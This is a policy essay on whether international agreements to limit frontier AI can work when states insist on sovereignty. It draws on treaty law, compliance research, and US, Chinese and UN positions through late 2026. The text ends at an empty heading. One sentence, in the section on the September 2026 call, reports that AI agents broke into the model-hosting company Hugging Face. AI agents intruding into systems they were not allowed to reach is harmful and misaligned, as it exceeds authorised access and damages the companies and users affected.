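# How far international agreements on frontier AI can hold when states assert national sovereignty

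## What sovereignty means and what states would be coordinating

International coordination on frontier AI would mean governments agreeing on common limits, tests or warnings for the most capable AI systems. Governments are already discussing such rules, and many also insist that no outside body may direct their policy. Whether these positions conflict depends on which kind of sovereignty a government means and what it would be promising.

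### Frontier AI and the states that host it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" separates them from older systems that did one job, such as reading scans or recommending films. The systems that meet this definition change as the technology improves, so an agreement that lists particular models would go out of date quickly.

Many proposals therefore set their limit in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The total is approximately the number of chips times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the chips actually reach, times the running time in seconds. Ten thousand chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform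 about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Compute is an attractive measure because outsiders can estimate it even when companies don't disclose it. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes, training duration or parameter counts (how many adjustable values a model has) for several of their largest systems. But compute measures what goes into a model, and size is an unreliable guide to ability. The report gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks.

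Few states host a frontier developer, and cost is a major reason. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its median estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, all of them American companies or parts of one, range from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI, with Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in between.

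China is the only other country near this level, though how near depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the Chinese share of ownership of the leading AI chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The gap in models is much narrower. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from a few other places, though "notable" is a looser category than "frontier". Taiwan hosts no leading developer, but it matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

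These governments would mostly be making promises about the conduct of private companies. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, so a state that accepts a limit on training has to make companies respect it. It is also not obvious which company the rule should address. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. A rule for developers and a rule for data centres can therefore apply to different firms, possibly in different countries.

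### Four things a government may mean by sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. That definition is too coarse for judging an agreement. In his book *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner divided sovereignty into four types, and a state can have one type without having another.

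**Domestic sovereignty** is the way authority is organised inside a state and the ability of its officials to exercise effective control there. Suppose an agreement required each government to collect reports on large training runs from developers in its territory. A government that complied would learn things that companies now keep to themselves, and its domestic control would grow. No foreign official would enter the country, goods and data would cross the border as before, and no state's legal standing would change.

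**Interdependence sovereignty** is a state's ability to regulate the people, goods, money and information that cross its borders. Control over AI chips looks weak. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with the smuggling of about $3 billion of chips, but trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, so smuggling is only suspected. An agreement to compare customs records on AI servers would strengthen border control on both sides without changing who governs Malaysia, who recognises it or who may give it orders.

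**International legal sovereignty** is recognition by other states. Taiwan has its own government, army and customs service, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. If an AI treaty admitted only members of the United Nations, Taiwan could not join. It would still control its territory and ports, and the treaty would not directly bind the place where most AI chips are made. If Taiwan were invited to sign as a state, China would probably refuse to take part.

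**Westphalian sovereignty**, named after the peace settlement of 1648, is freedom from outside authority within one's own territory. An international agency with the power to halt a training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia would directly limit that freedom. The host state would keep its recognition, its border controls and its police, but the agency would have final authority on one subject.

In practice people use the fourth sense more loosely. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies Krasner's scheme to AI policy and counts South Korea's reaction to GPT-4 as an example of this sense. The OpenAI model had described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan, a description the South Korean government rejects, and the episode encouraged work on Korean models. But a chatbot's answer doesn't take any decision away from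 Korean officials. The worry is about dependence and influence, which a clause forbidding foreign inspectors would not address.

Such worries feed the demand for sovereign AI, a state's effort to keep AI computing, data, models or rules under its own control. In *Sovereign AI* (2025), Singh and Sengupta, two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, treat it as a matter of degree because no country controls its whole AI supply chain.

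A government can gain sovereignty in one of the four senses by giving up some in another. For example, foreign customs monitors in a port would help the host state stop smuggling, but would also put outsiders inside its administration. When a delegation objects to a draft "on grounds of sovereignty", it is useful to ask which sense it means, since it may accept shared customs data but not resident monitors.

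Krasner argues that states hold to these principles less firmly than their speeches suggest. He uses the term "organized hypocrisy" for long-standing norms that rulers frequently violate. Leaders have usually, though not always, reserved recognition for legally independent states, and they have treated the exclusion of outside authority as more negotiable. He argues that rulers want above all to stay in power and compromise the principle when that helps them. If he is right, a sovereignty objection to an AI rule is evidence about a government's interests at that moment, and it may soften when those interests change.

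### Consent, and the duty that follows from it

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, names free consent among the principles that states universally recognise. Under Article 6, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties.

A government might still argue that some powers are too central to sign away, as Germany did unsuccessfully in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). On 21 March 1921 the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship on hire to a French company, reached the Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Germany had declared itself neutral in the war between Poland and Russia, and the canal's traffic director turned the ship away under German neutrality orders. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles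 required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. The *Wimbledon* waited eleven days and then went round by the Danish straits, which took two more. Britain, France, Italy and Japan brought the dispute before the Permanent Court of International Justice.

The judges rejected Germany's argument that a neutral state's right to stop war supplies was an essential part of its sovereignty and could not be renounced in advance. They reasoned that a treaty restricts how a state exercises its sovereign rights, but that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by concluding one, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty." They pointed to the Suez and Panama canals, where warships and contraband had passed without anyone thinking that this compromised the neutrality of the state whose territory they crossed.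 Germany had to pay for the ship's lost time and fuel.

The United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952), a text in the yearbook of its International Law Commission, repeats the Court's sentence and then turns to the opposite case, protected states. These states usually had no power to make treaties because a stronger state made treaties for them, so being unable to make such promises was a mark of dependence. By the same logic, a government that accepts a limit on training compute is using its sovereignty, and one that refuses to sign because it is sovereign is making a policy choice that the law does not compel.

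In the same judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a clause limiting sovereignty should be read narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, but it declined to read Article 380 in a way that contradicted its plain words. If an AI agreement used a vaguer phrase, such as "appropriate access" to data centres, a host state could argue that it meant very little.

The case is a poor example of consent. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists coercion of a state by force among the grounds that make a treaty invalid. The principle still stands, but a deal between the United States and China would require both states to be willing, which the Allies did not need Germany to be in 1919.

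A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* sets out this rule, known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a party may not use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty, as Germany had tried to do with its neutrality orders. A narrow exception concerns a state's internal rules on who may conclude treaties. If a legislature freed its AI companies from a limit that the country had accepted by treaty, the country would still be in breach.

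Krasner observes that no authority structure exists to prevent rulers from violating the domestic autonomy of other states. For the same reason, if a state broke an AI treaty, it would be up to the other parties to respond. They would have no court to turn to unless the agreement provided for one, as the Treaty of Versailles did when it allowed any interested power to take disputes with Germany over the Kiel Canal to court.

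### Treaty, pledge, standard and delegated authority

Governments can put the same rule into forms that limit their own freedom to very different degrees. One example is a rule that developers must test a new model's ability to help build biological weapons before they release the model.

| Form | What it is | The testing rule in this form | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | A written agreement between states under international law | Each state undertakes to forbid the release of untested models | The legal freedom to permit such releases while the treaty is in force |
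| Political pledge | A public promise without legal force | Leaders announce that developers in their countries will test | Some reputation, if it goes back on its word |
| Technical standard | A common method or specification, usually the work of experts | A committee publishes the test procedure and a way to report results | Nothing, until a law, contract or treaty requires the method |
| Delegated authority | A power to decide that states hand to a common body | An agency rules on whether a model has passed, and the ruling binds | The last word on that subject |

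A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. Under the United Nations convention, a written agreement between states that international law governs is a treaty "whatever its particular designation". A document called an "accord", "memorandum" or "charter" may therefore be binding or non-binding. Negotiators who want only a pledge should say so in the text. Otherwise, one government may think it has made a political gesture while its partner thinks it holds a legal promise, and they will quarrel at the first difficulty.

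States also combine these forms. They normally create a body with delegated powers by treaty, so delegation begins with consent, but the body can later take particular decisions that a member opposes. A treaty without delegation leaves each government to carry out its own promise. A government can therefore refuse "global governance" of AI and still sign a treaty with precise limits, because it may object to an international agency rather than to the limits. A standard can spread even further, since companies may adopt a common test for commercial reasons before any government has made a commitment.

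The law therefore leaves governments free to bind themselves on frontier AI as tightly or as loosely as they like. But it cannot determine which kinds of promise governments will keep when they highly value their freedom of action, so anyone designing an agreement has to find that out.

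## How to tell whether an agreement changes what states do

Anyone designing an agreement needs to know both whether states comply with it and whether it is effective. Compliance is the match between what a state does and what it promised, while effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the agreement causes, compared with what would have happened without it. States can comply perfectly with an ineffective agreement. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to the quotas that its commission set. The whale population crashed anyway because the quotas were too high.

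### The managerial view

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes belong to the managerial school of political science, which treats a breach as a problem to solve rather than an offence to punish. They assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials save effort by following an existing rule instead of repeatedly working out whether to follow it. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and most officials feel some obligation to obey the law. They don't claim that anyone can prove this assumption, and they ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

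The Chayeses think that when states do fall short, they have seldom decided to cheat. Often the text is ambiguous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed certain radars only on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km from its border, and it was arguable whether that was still the periphery.

Sometimes a government lacks the capacity to do what it promised. A state that agrees to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to change how power companies and motorists behave, which takes legislation, detailed regulations, competent staff and money. An AI agreement that limits private developers would have the same weakness. When a treaty requires slow economic change, some parties will also be behind schedule for years.

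If this diagnosis is right, an AI agreement mainly needs precise definitions, a way to settle disputes about them, and technical help for regulators. Sanctions would be a minor part of it. Military and economic penalties are costly and hard to organise, and the Chayeses doubt that they work.

The Chayeses also describe a harder case. After the United States did not react to the radars 400 km inside the border, the Soviet Union built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border. The Chayeses consider this the only alleged Soviet violation of an arms control treaty that could not reasonably be disputed. Some observers thought that American silence about the earlier radars had contributed to the choice of site.

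### Shallow promises are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that states rarely punish violations, but they dispute that this shows agreements change what states do. A school orchestra that plays few wrong notes may be skilled or may have chosen easy music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A good compliance record might therefore show only that states promise what they were going to do anyway.

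To separate these possibilities, Downs and colleagues use depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishment, and illustrate this with a model of two states that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. The victim can punish cheating by raising its own tariffs for a number of periods. Two periods are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

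Those numbers depend on the model's assumed payoffs and on states valuing the next period's gains at 95% of the present one's. A more robust general result is that a loss deters cheating when it is at least as large as the gain from cheating, whether or not it matches the harm to the victim.

Past agreements give this view a good deal of support. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II allowed both sides to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, roughly what they had already planned. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, seems to require much more change from states, but most of the cuts in emissions came before they ratified it.

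Enforcement can get stronger as states make deeper commitments, as it did in trade. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a dispute could veto retaliation, and members authorised sanctions only once. The round of negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) removed this veto and also lowered many of the remaining trade barriers.

The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are awkward cases for Downs and colleagues. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated whole classes of missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties look deep only compared with the plans of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This is a weak answer for the INF Treaty, which the United States and the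 Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A state can apparently make deep cuts without a threat of punishment when its leaders have changed their minds about what they need.

Some breaches are deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious, and states violated it unusually often. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced. Vague wording or a shortage of administrators cannot easily explain a gap that large.

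Both schools accept that the compliance record reflects what states were willing to promise. Chayes and Chayes themselves observe that essential parties may refuse strict rules when they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators then settle for looser ones. For AI, I expect the managerial remedies to help a lot with an agreement to share incident reports, which is easy to keep. There is much less evidence that they would work for a deep limit on training.

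### Scoring the change

Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a common scale for measuring effectiveness and applied it to European treaties on air pollution. Their score compares the actual result with what would have happened without the agreement and with the joint optimum, the result that would be best for all the parties taken together.

Score = (actual result − no-agreement result) ÷ (joint optimum − no-agreement result)

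A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the parties reached the joint optimum. Suppose two countries would carry out 20 large AI training runs in a year without an agreement. They sign an agreement that permits 15, and carry out exactly 15. If the joint optimum was 5, they have complied fully, but the score is (15 − 20) ÷ (5 − 20), or 0.33. The table compares this invented case with three others.

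| Invented case | Runs without an agreement | Runs permitted | Actual runs | Joint optimum | Did the parties comply? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate limit, kept | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 | Yes | 0.33 |
| Strict limit, broken | 20 | 8 | 10 | 5 | No | 0.67 |
| Limit close to existing plans | 16 | 15 | 15 | 5 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Limit above existing plans | 14 | 15 | 14 | 5 | Yes | 0 |

The agreement that the parties broke achieved twice as much as the moderate one they kept, so ranking these cases by compliance rate alone would put them in the wrong order. Breaches can still do harm, because a broken limit may collapse the following year.

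The score's weakness is that nobody can observe two of its three inputs. Governments are likely to disagree about the joint optimum, since one that thinks frontier AI is mostly safe will set that optimum far higher than one that fears losing control of the technology. The no-agreement result is a factual matter, but people still have to estimate it, and Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at signing or the trend of the preceding years.

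In a fast-growing industry, comparing a limit with last year's activity can give the opposite answer to comparing it with the projected trend. Suppose two countries carried out 12 training runs last year and the trend points to 20 next year. A limit of 15 would require no cut from last year's level, but a cut of a quarter from the trend. The trend is usually the better guide for AI, but it can also mislead, for example if a chip shortage would have slowed training anyway. The companies' investment plans and chip orders from before the negotiations would be better evidence than either.

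### Who signs, and why that distorts the evidence

States choose whether to join an agreement, and whatever led them to join may also explain what they do afterwards. This selection bias makes it hard to estimate what would have happened without the agreement by comparing states that signed with states that did not. If a hundred governments without a frontier developer signed a ban on very large training runs, all of them would comply, but the number of runs worldwide would stay the same.

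Political scientists have argued about the size of this bias in the case of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries can join the IMF before accepting Article VIII of its founding treaty, which commits them not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, without IMF approval. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment constrained them.

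Jana von Stein (2005) reanalysed the question with a statistical model meant to account for unobserved reasons for accepting the article. She found that those reasons explained much of the compliance, and that the commitment itself did little to constrain states. On her account, the treaty mostly serves as a screen, because the states that accept it were already likely to comply.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection bias was a problem, but pointed out that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the data, and argued that selection bias explained little of the gap between the two estimates. The size of the effect remains uncertain, and two competent analyses of the same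 treaty disagree about whether it changed much at all.

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, showed that statistical models can find effects of an agreement where none should exist. They replicated 94 models from sixteen studies and found that GATT or WTO membership had a "significant" effect on 34% of outcomes with little or no theoretical connection to it. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold.

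A deal between the United States and China would be even harder to evaluate, because two countries are too few for a statistical comparison. Judging whether it worked would require direct evidence of what each government and its companies had planned and why those plans changed.

### What the largest review of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues looked for every quantitative evaluation of a treaty among more than two countries. From about 24,000 records they found 224 relevant studies. Of these, 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results. The researchers converted the results to a common scale to compare outcomes as different as trade volumes and child labour.

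*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by study team members Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime issues and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference.

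This favours Downs and colleagues over the managerial school. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement mechanisms among the planned comparisons. But Mathieu Poirier explained in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that "enforcement" covered only treaties that provide for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. A government's informal threat to resume what it had given up would not count, though such threats are the most likely form of pressure between great powers. Poirier also noted that trade and finance treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism.

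There are several reasons not to lean heavily on these results for AI:

- The review left out treaties between only two countries, so it says little about a deal between Washington and Beijing.
- "No significant effect" may mean that a treaty failed or that researchers have studied it too little. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge both possibilities, and 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence.
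- Selection bias runs through the underlying studies. States may attach penalties to the agreements that they already take most seriously, in which case the penalties would get credit for the commitment. The success of trade treaties is open to a similar doubt, given what Chaudoin and colleagues found about the WTO.

The review also found larger effects when researchers measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself may influence governments. Governments may instead sign once they have already begun to change course, as von Stein would predict.

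### Why the choice of rule matters

Ronald Mitchell's study of oil pollution at sea avoids part of the selection problem by comparing two kinds of rule for the same industry. Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage, then pump the oily water overboard before loading again. Governments first limited how much oil a ship could discharge. In the 1970s they also required certain equipment, including separate tanks for ballast water on large new tankers.

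Mitchell found that tanker owners widely ignored the limits on discharging oil but overwhelmingly obeyed the rules on equipment, even though the equipment was expensive. This was largely because equipment violations were easier to see and act on. A crew could pump out oil far from land, and an official who later found a slick would struggle to prove which ship had left it. The shipbuilder, the insurer and the port inspector could all see that a ballast tank was missing. The classification societies that certify ships could withhold the papers a tanker needed to trade, and ports could detain it.

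The tanker case complicates the finding that transparency rules make no measurable difference. Visibility worked for tankers because the rule made violations show up where people were already looking, and because those violations had consequences. A general duty to publish reports may not expose violations in this way or attach consequences to them.

The closest AI equivalent would be a rule about the hardware in data centres, which is easier to inspect than what developers do with it. But outsiders would learn less about the conduct that worries them from compliance with a hardware rule. A tanker with separate ballast tanks has far less oily water to discharge, whereas the same data centre can train a prohibited model or serve customers.

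### Questions to ask of an AI agreement

1. What would each state and its companies have done without the agreement? Negotiators should record an estimate before signing, with the evidence for it, because every party will have a reason to revise it later.
2. How far does the limit depart from that estimate, and how much of the distance to the joint optimum would full compliance cover? If the parties disagree about the optimum, they can calculate the score for each view.
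3. Which signatories could break the promise at all? The conduct of the states that host frontier developers should count separately from the overall compliance rate.
4. Did anything else change at the same time? A shortage of chips or electricity, or a fall in investment, could reduce training without any help from diplomats.
5. When a party falls short, was the text unclear, did its regulators lack the means, or did it decide to cheat? Clearer definitions and technical help address the first two causes but do little about the third.
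6. Who would notice a violation, and could they do anything about it?
7. Could the activity move somewhere that the rule doesn't reach, such as a non-member state or a series of runs just below the threshold? If so, the number of prohibited runs could fall while the total amount of training stayed the same.

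## What governments have claimed, agreed and refused on AI

By early December 2026, governments had signed several joint statements on frontier AI but had not given any global body power over a developer. The United States opposes creating such a body. China supports a larger role for the United Nations, but it did not join the states that called in September 2026 for work on a new international institution. Many other governments want common rules, and some of them also want to depend less on foreign technology. All these governments appeal to sovereignty, often to defend different things.

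### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, no other country pushed back against multilateral rules in that week's discussions. The United States had refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration earlier that year but had not then rejected global governance outright.

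In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi in February, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He also advised other governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination." Those two categories leave out a treaty that sets a precise limit and has each state enforce it through its own laws and officials. By the judges' reasoning in the *Wimbledon* case, a government that signed such a treaty would be using its sovereignty.

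In the same speech, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people" while the country charts its own destiny. He considered complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. Instead, he argued, governments should adopt the best available components now, many of them American, while their own companies develop alternatives.

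The definition suits a country that wants to sell AI technology abroad, but it leaves out who controls future supply. Kratsios praised President Trump for repealing an earlier American export rule that had put India in what Kratsios called a "supposed second tier". Successive American administrations wrote and repealed that rule without needing India's consent.

On 1 September 2026 a White House official said the United States would ask the G20, a group of major economies, not to create new institutions to govern AI. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the G20 cannot compel its members, but that national governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. Canada signalled it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

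Trump and Kratsios repeated the refusal at the UN three weeks later. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that Trump also urged governments to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which is why recent American statements use that word for AI in general. Kratsios accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance". Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he encouraged each country to regulate for its own people. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation at the same meeting.

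American officials claim that no outside body should decide how Americans develop AI, and that nobody needs to slow the technology down. A government could hold either view without the other, but Kratsios combined them when he told the Council that there was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. If the United States objected only to outside authority, a treaty that left enforcement to each state might satisfy it, but no change of institution would do so if it objected to the limit itself.

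There is evidence for both readings. Kratsios's appeal to each country's own legislators is about who decides. But Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. CSIS also links the refusal to a plan to make American technology and standards the world's default. A negotiator should therefore expect some American resistance even to a treaty with no international agency.

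The US position may still change. In Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. The Biden administration then supported the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said of superintelligence that "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." This was not a commitment, but he accepted that someone should monitor it. His government has also opened a separate dialogue on AI with China.

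### China's support for the United Nations

Chinese diplomats want international institutions to shape the rules for AI. In the Security Council debate of September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for norms and standards developed by consensus. He also condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS reads as a reference to American export controls. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, treats the UN as the main forum. The Chinese government also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that month and suggested Shanghai as its seat.

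In September 2026, Fu Cong, China's permanent representative at the UN, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He objected to attempts to make other countries choose one side's technology over China's, and argued that AI should not become a game for rich countries. He also wanted large technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

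China's sovereignty argument is mainly about equal standing and freedom from foreign pressure. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls on suppliers of AI to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. China gives up little freedom of action by supporting rules made by consensus, because China could block any decision it opposed. CSIS adds that such rules would dilute American influence.

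It is much less clear what China would let a UN body do. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But "oversight" can mean anything from annual discussions to inspections of Chinese data centres, and China's willingness to join discussions is weak evidence that it would accept inspections.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

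The UN has created two bodies on AI, and neither can give orders to a state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, much as existing UN bodies do for climate change and atomic radiation. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. A UN advisory body recommended a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, and at a summit that month governments promised to establish them. After negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, the General Assembly approved the details by consensus in August 2025.

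The first Dialogue session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, called it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to AI governance, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Its agenda ranges from the safe development of AI to poorer countries' lack of computing capacity and expertise, but governments excluded military uses. Kratsios had already complained in New Delhi that the Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

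By September the panel had published its first thematic brief. El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it and invited outside experts to contribute, including staff of frontier AI laboratories and safety institutes.

CSIS found that many governments, especially in the developing world, stressed the right of states to shape the panel, while many Western governments preferred independent experts chosen on merit. Who controls the panel would matter to an agreement that took effect when models reached a certain capability level, because somebody would have to judge whether a model had reached it. A government would find it harder to dismiss a finding by scientists it had helped select, but it might select scientists it could rely on to avoid awkward findings.

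### What governments and companies have signed

Most of the early promises came from a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The table shows three texts from those summits alongside the two main statements of autumn 2026.

| Text | United States | China | What the signatories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | To cooperate on understanding the risks of frontier AI |
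| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Several companies signed | One company signed at launch | Developers would publish how they handle severe risks |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Non-binding principles for open, inclusive and safe AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Not among the signatories | Not among the signatories | Requests for testing, common standards and work on an international institution |
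| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, November 2026 | Government did not sign, four companies based there did | Not among the signatories | Common evaluation methods, warnings about incidents, and shutdown mechanisms |

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which did not require either to do anything specific. In Downs and colleagues' terms, it had almost no depth. The Seoul commitments were more specific, but companies made them, so a company that broke one would not put its government in breach.

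### The September 2026 call

The leaders of Norway and Finland published their call on 21 September 2026, two months after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
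2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Representatives of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the statement at its launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government published it the next day with 21 countries as signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the same six absentees.

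Support had grown to 30 countries and the Commission by 22 October, according to *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* noted that the United States and China were still missing in late October. Their absence limits what the supporters can achieve, since nearly all of the leading developers are based in those two countries.

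The wording also leaves open the main sovereignty question, which is whether each state's own regulator or the new institution would enforce the mandatory tests. The signatories asked UN members to "explore" the institution, so a government could sign without deciding how much power the institution should have.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland would personally prefer an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN. But he wants to keep the options open so that nobody rejects the body merely for being under the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale "sub control uman"*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, suggested that the smaller G7 and G20 could address the subject with more focus. Flexibility about the venue is unlikely to be enough for the United States, because American officials object to such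 a body's authority as well as to its place in the UN, and the country has also asked the G20 not to create AI institutions.

Leaders from 31 countries discussed the next steps online on 28 October, and Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested states will now study possible international mechanisms. The two suggestions from that meeting were more modest than a new agency, and neither would put a state under outside authority. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that willing countries begin with a pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents securely. The reports would include near misses, which aviation authorities already study to prevent accidents. Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed opening the international network of AI safety institutes to every willing country and wanted countries to recognise one another's safety evaluations.

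### The Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact

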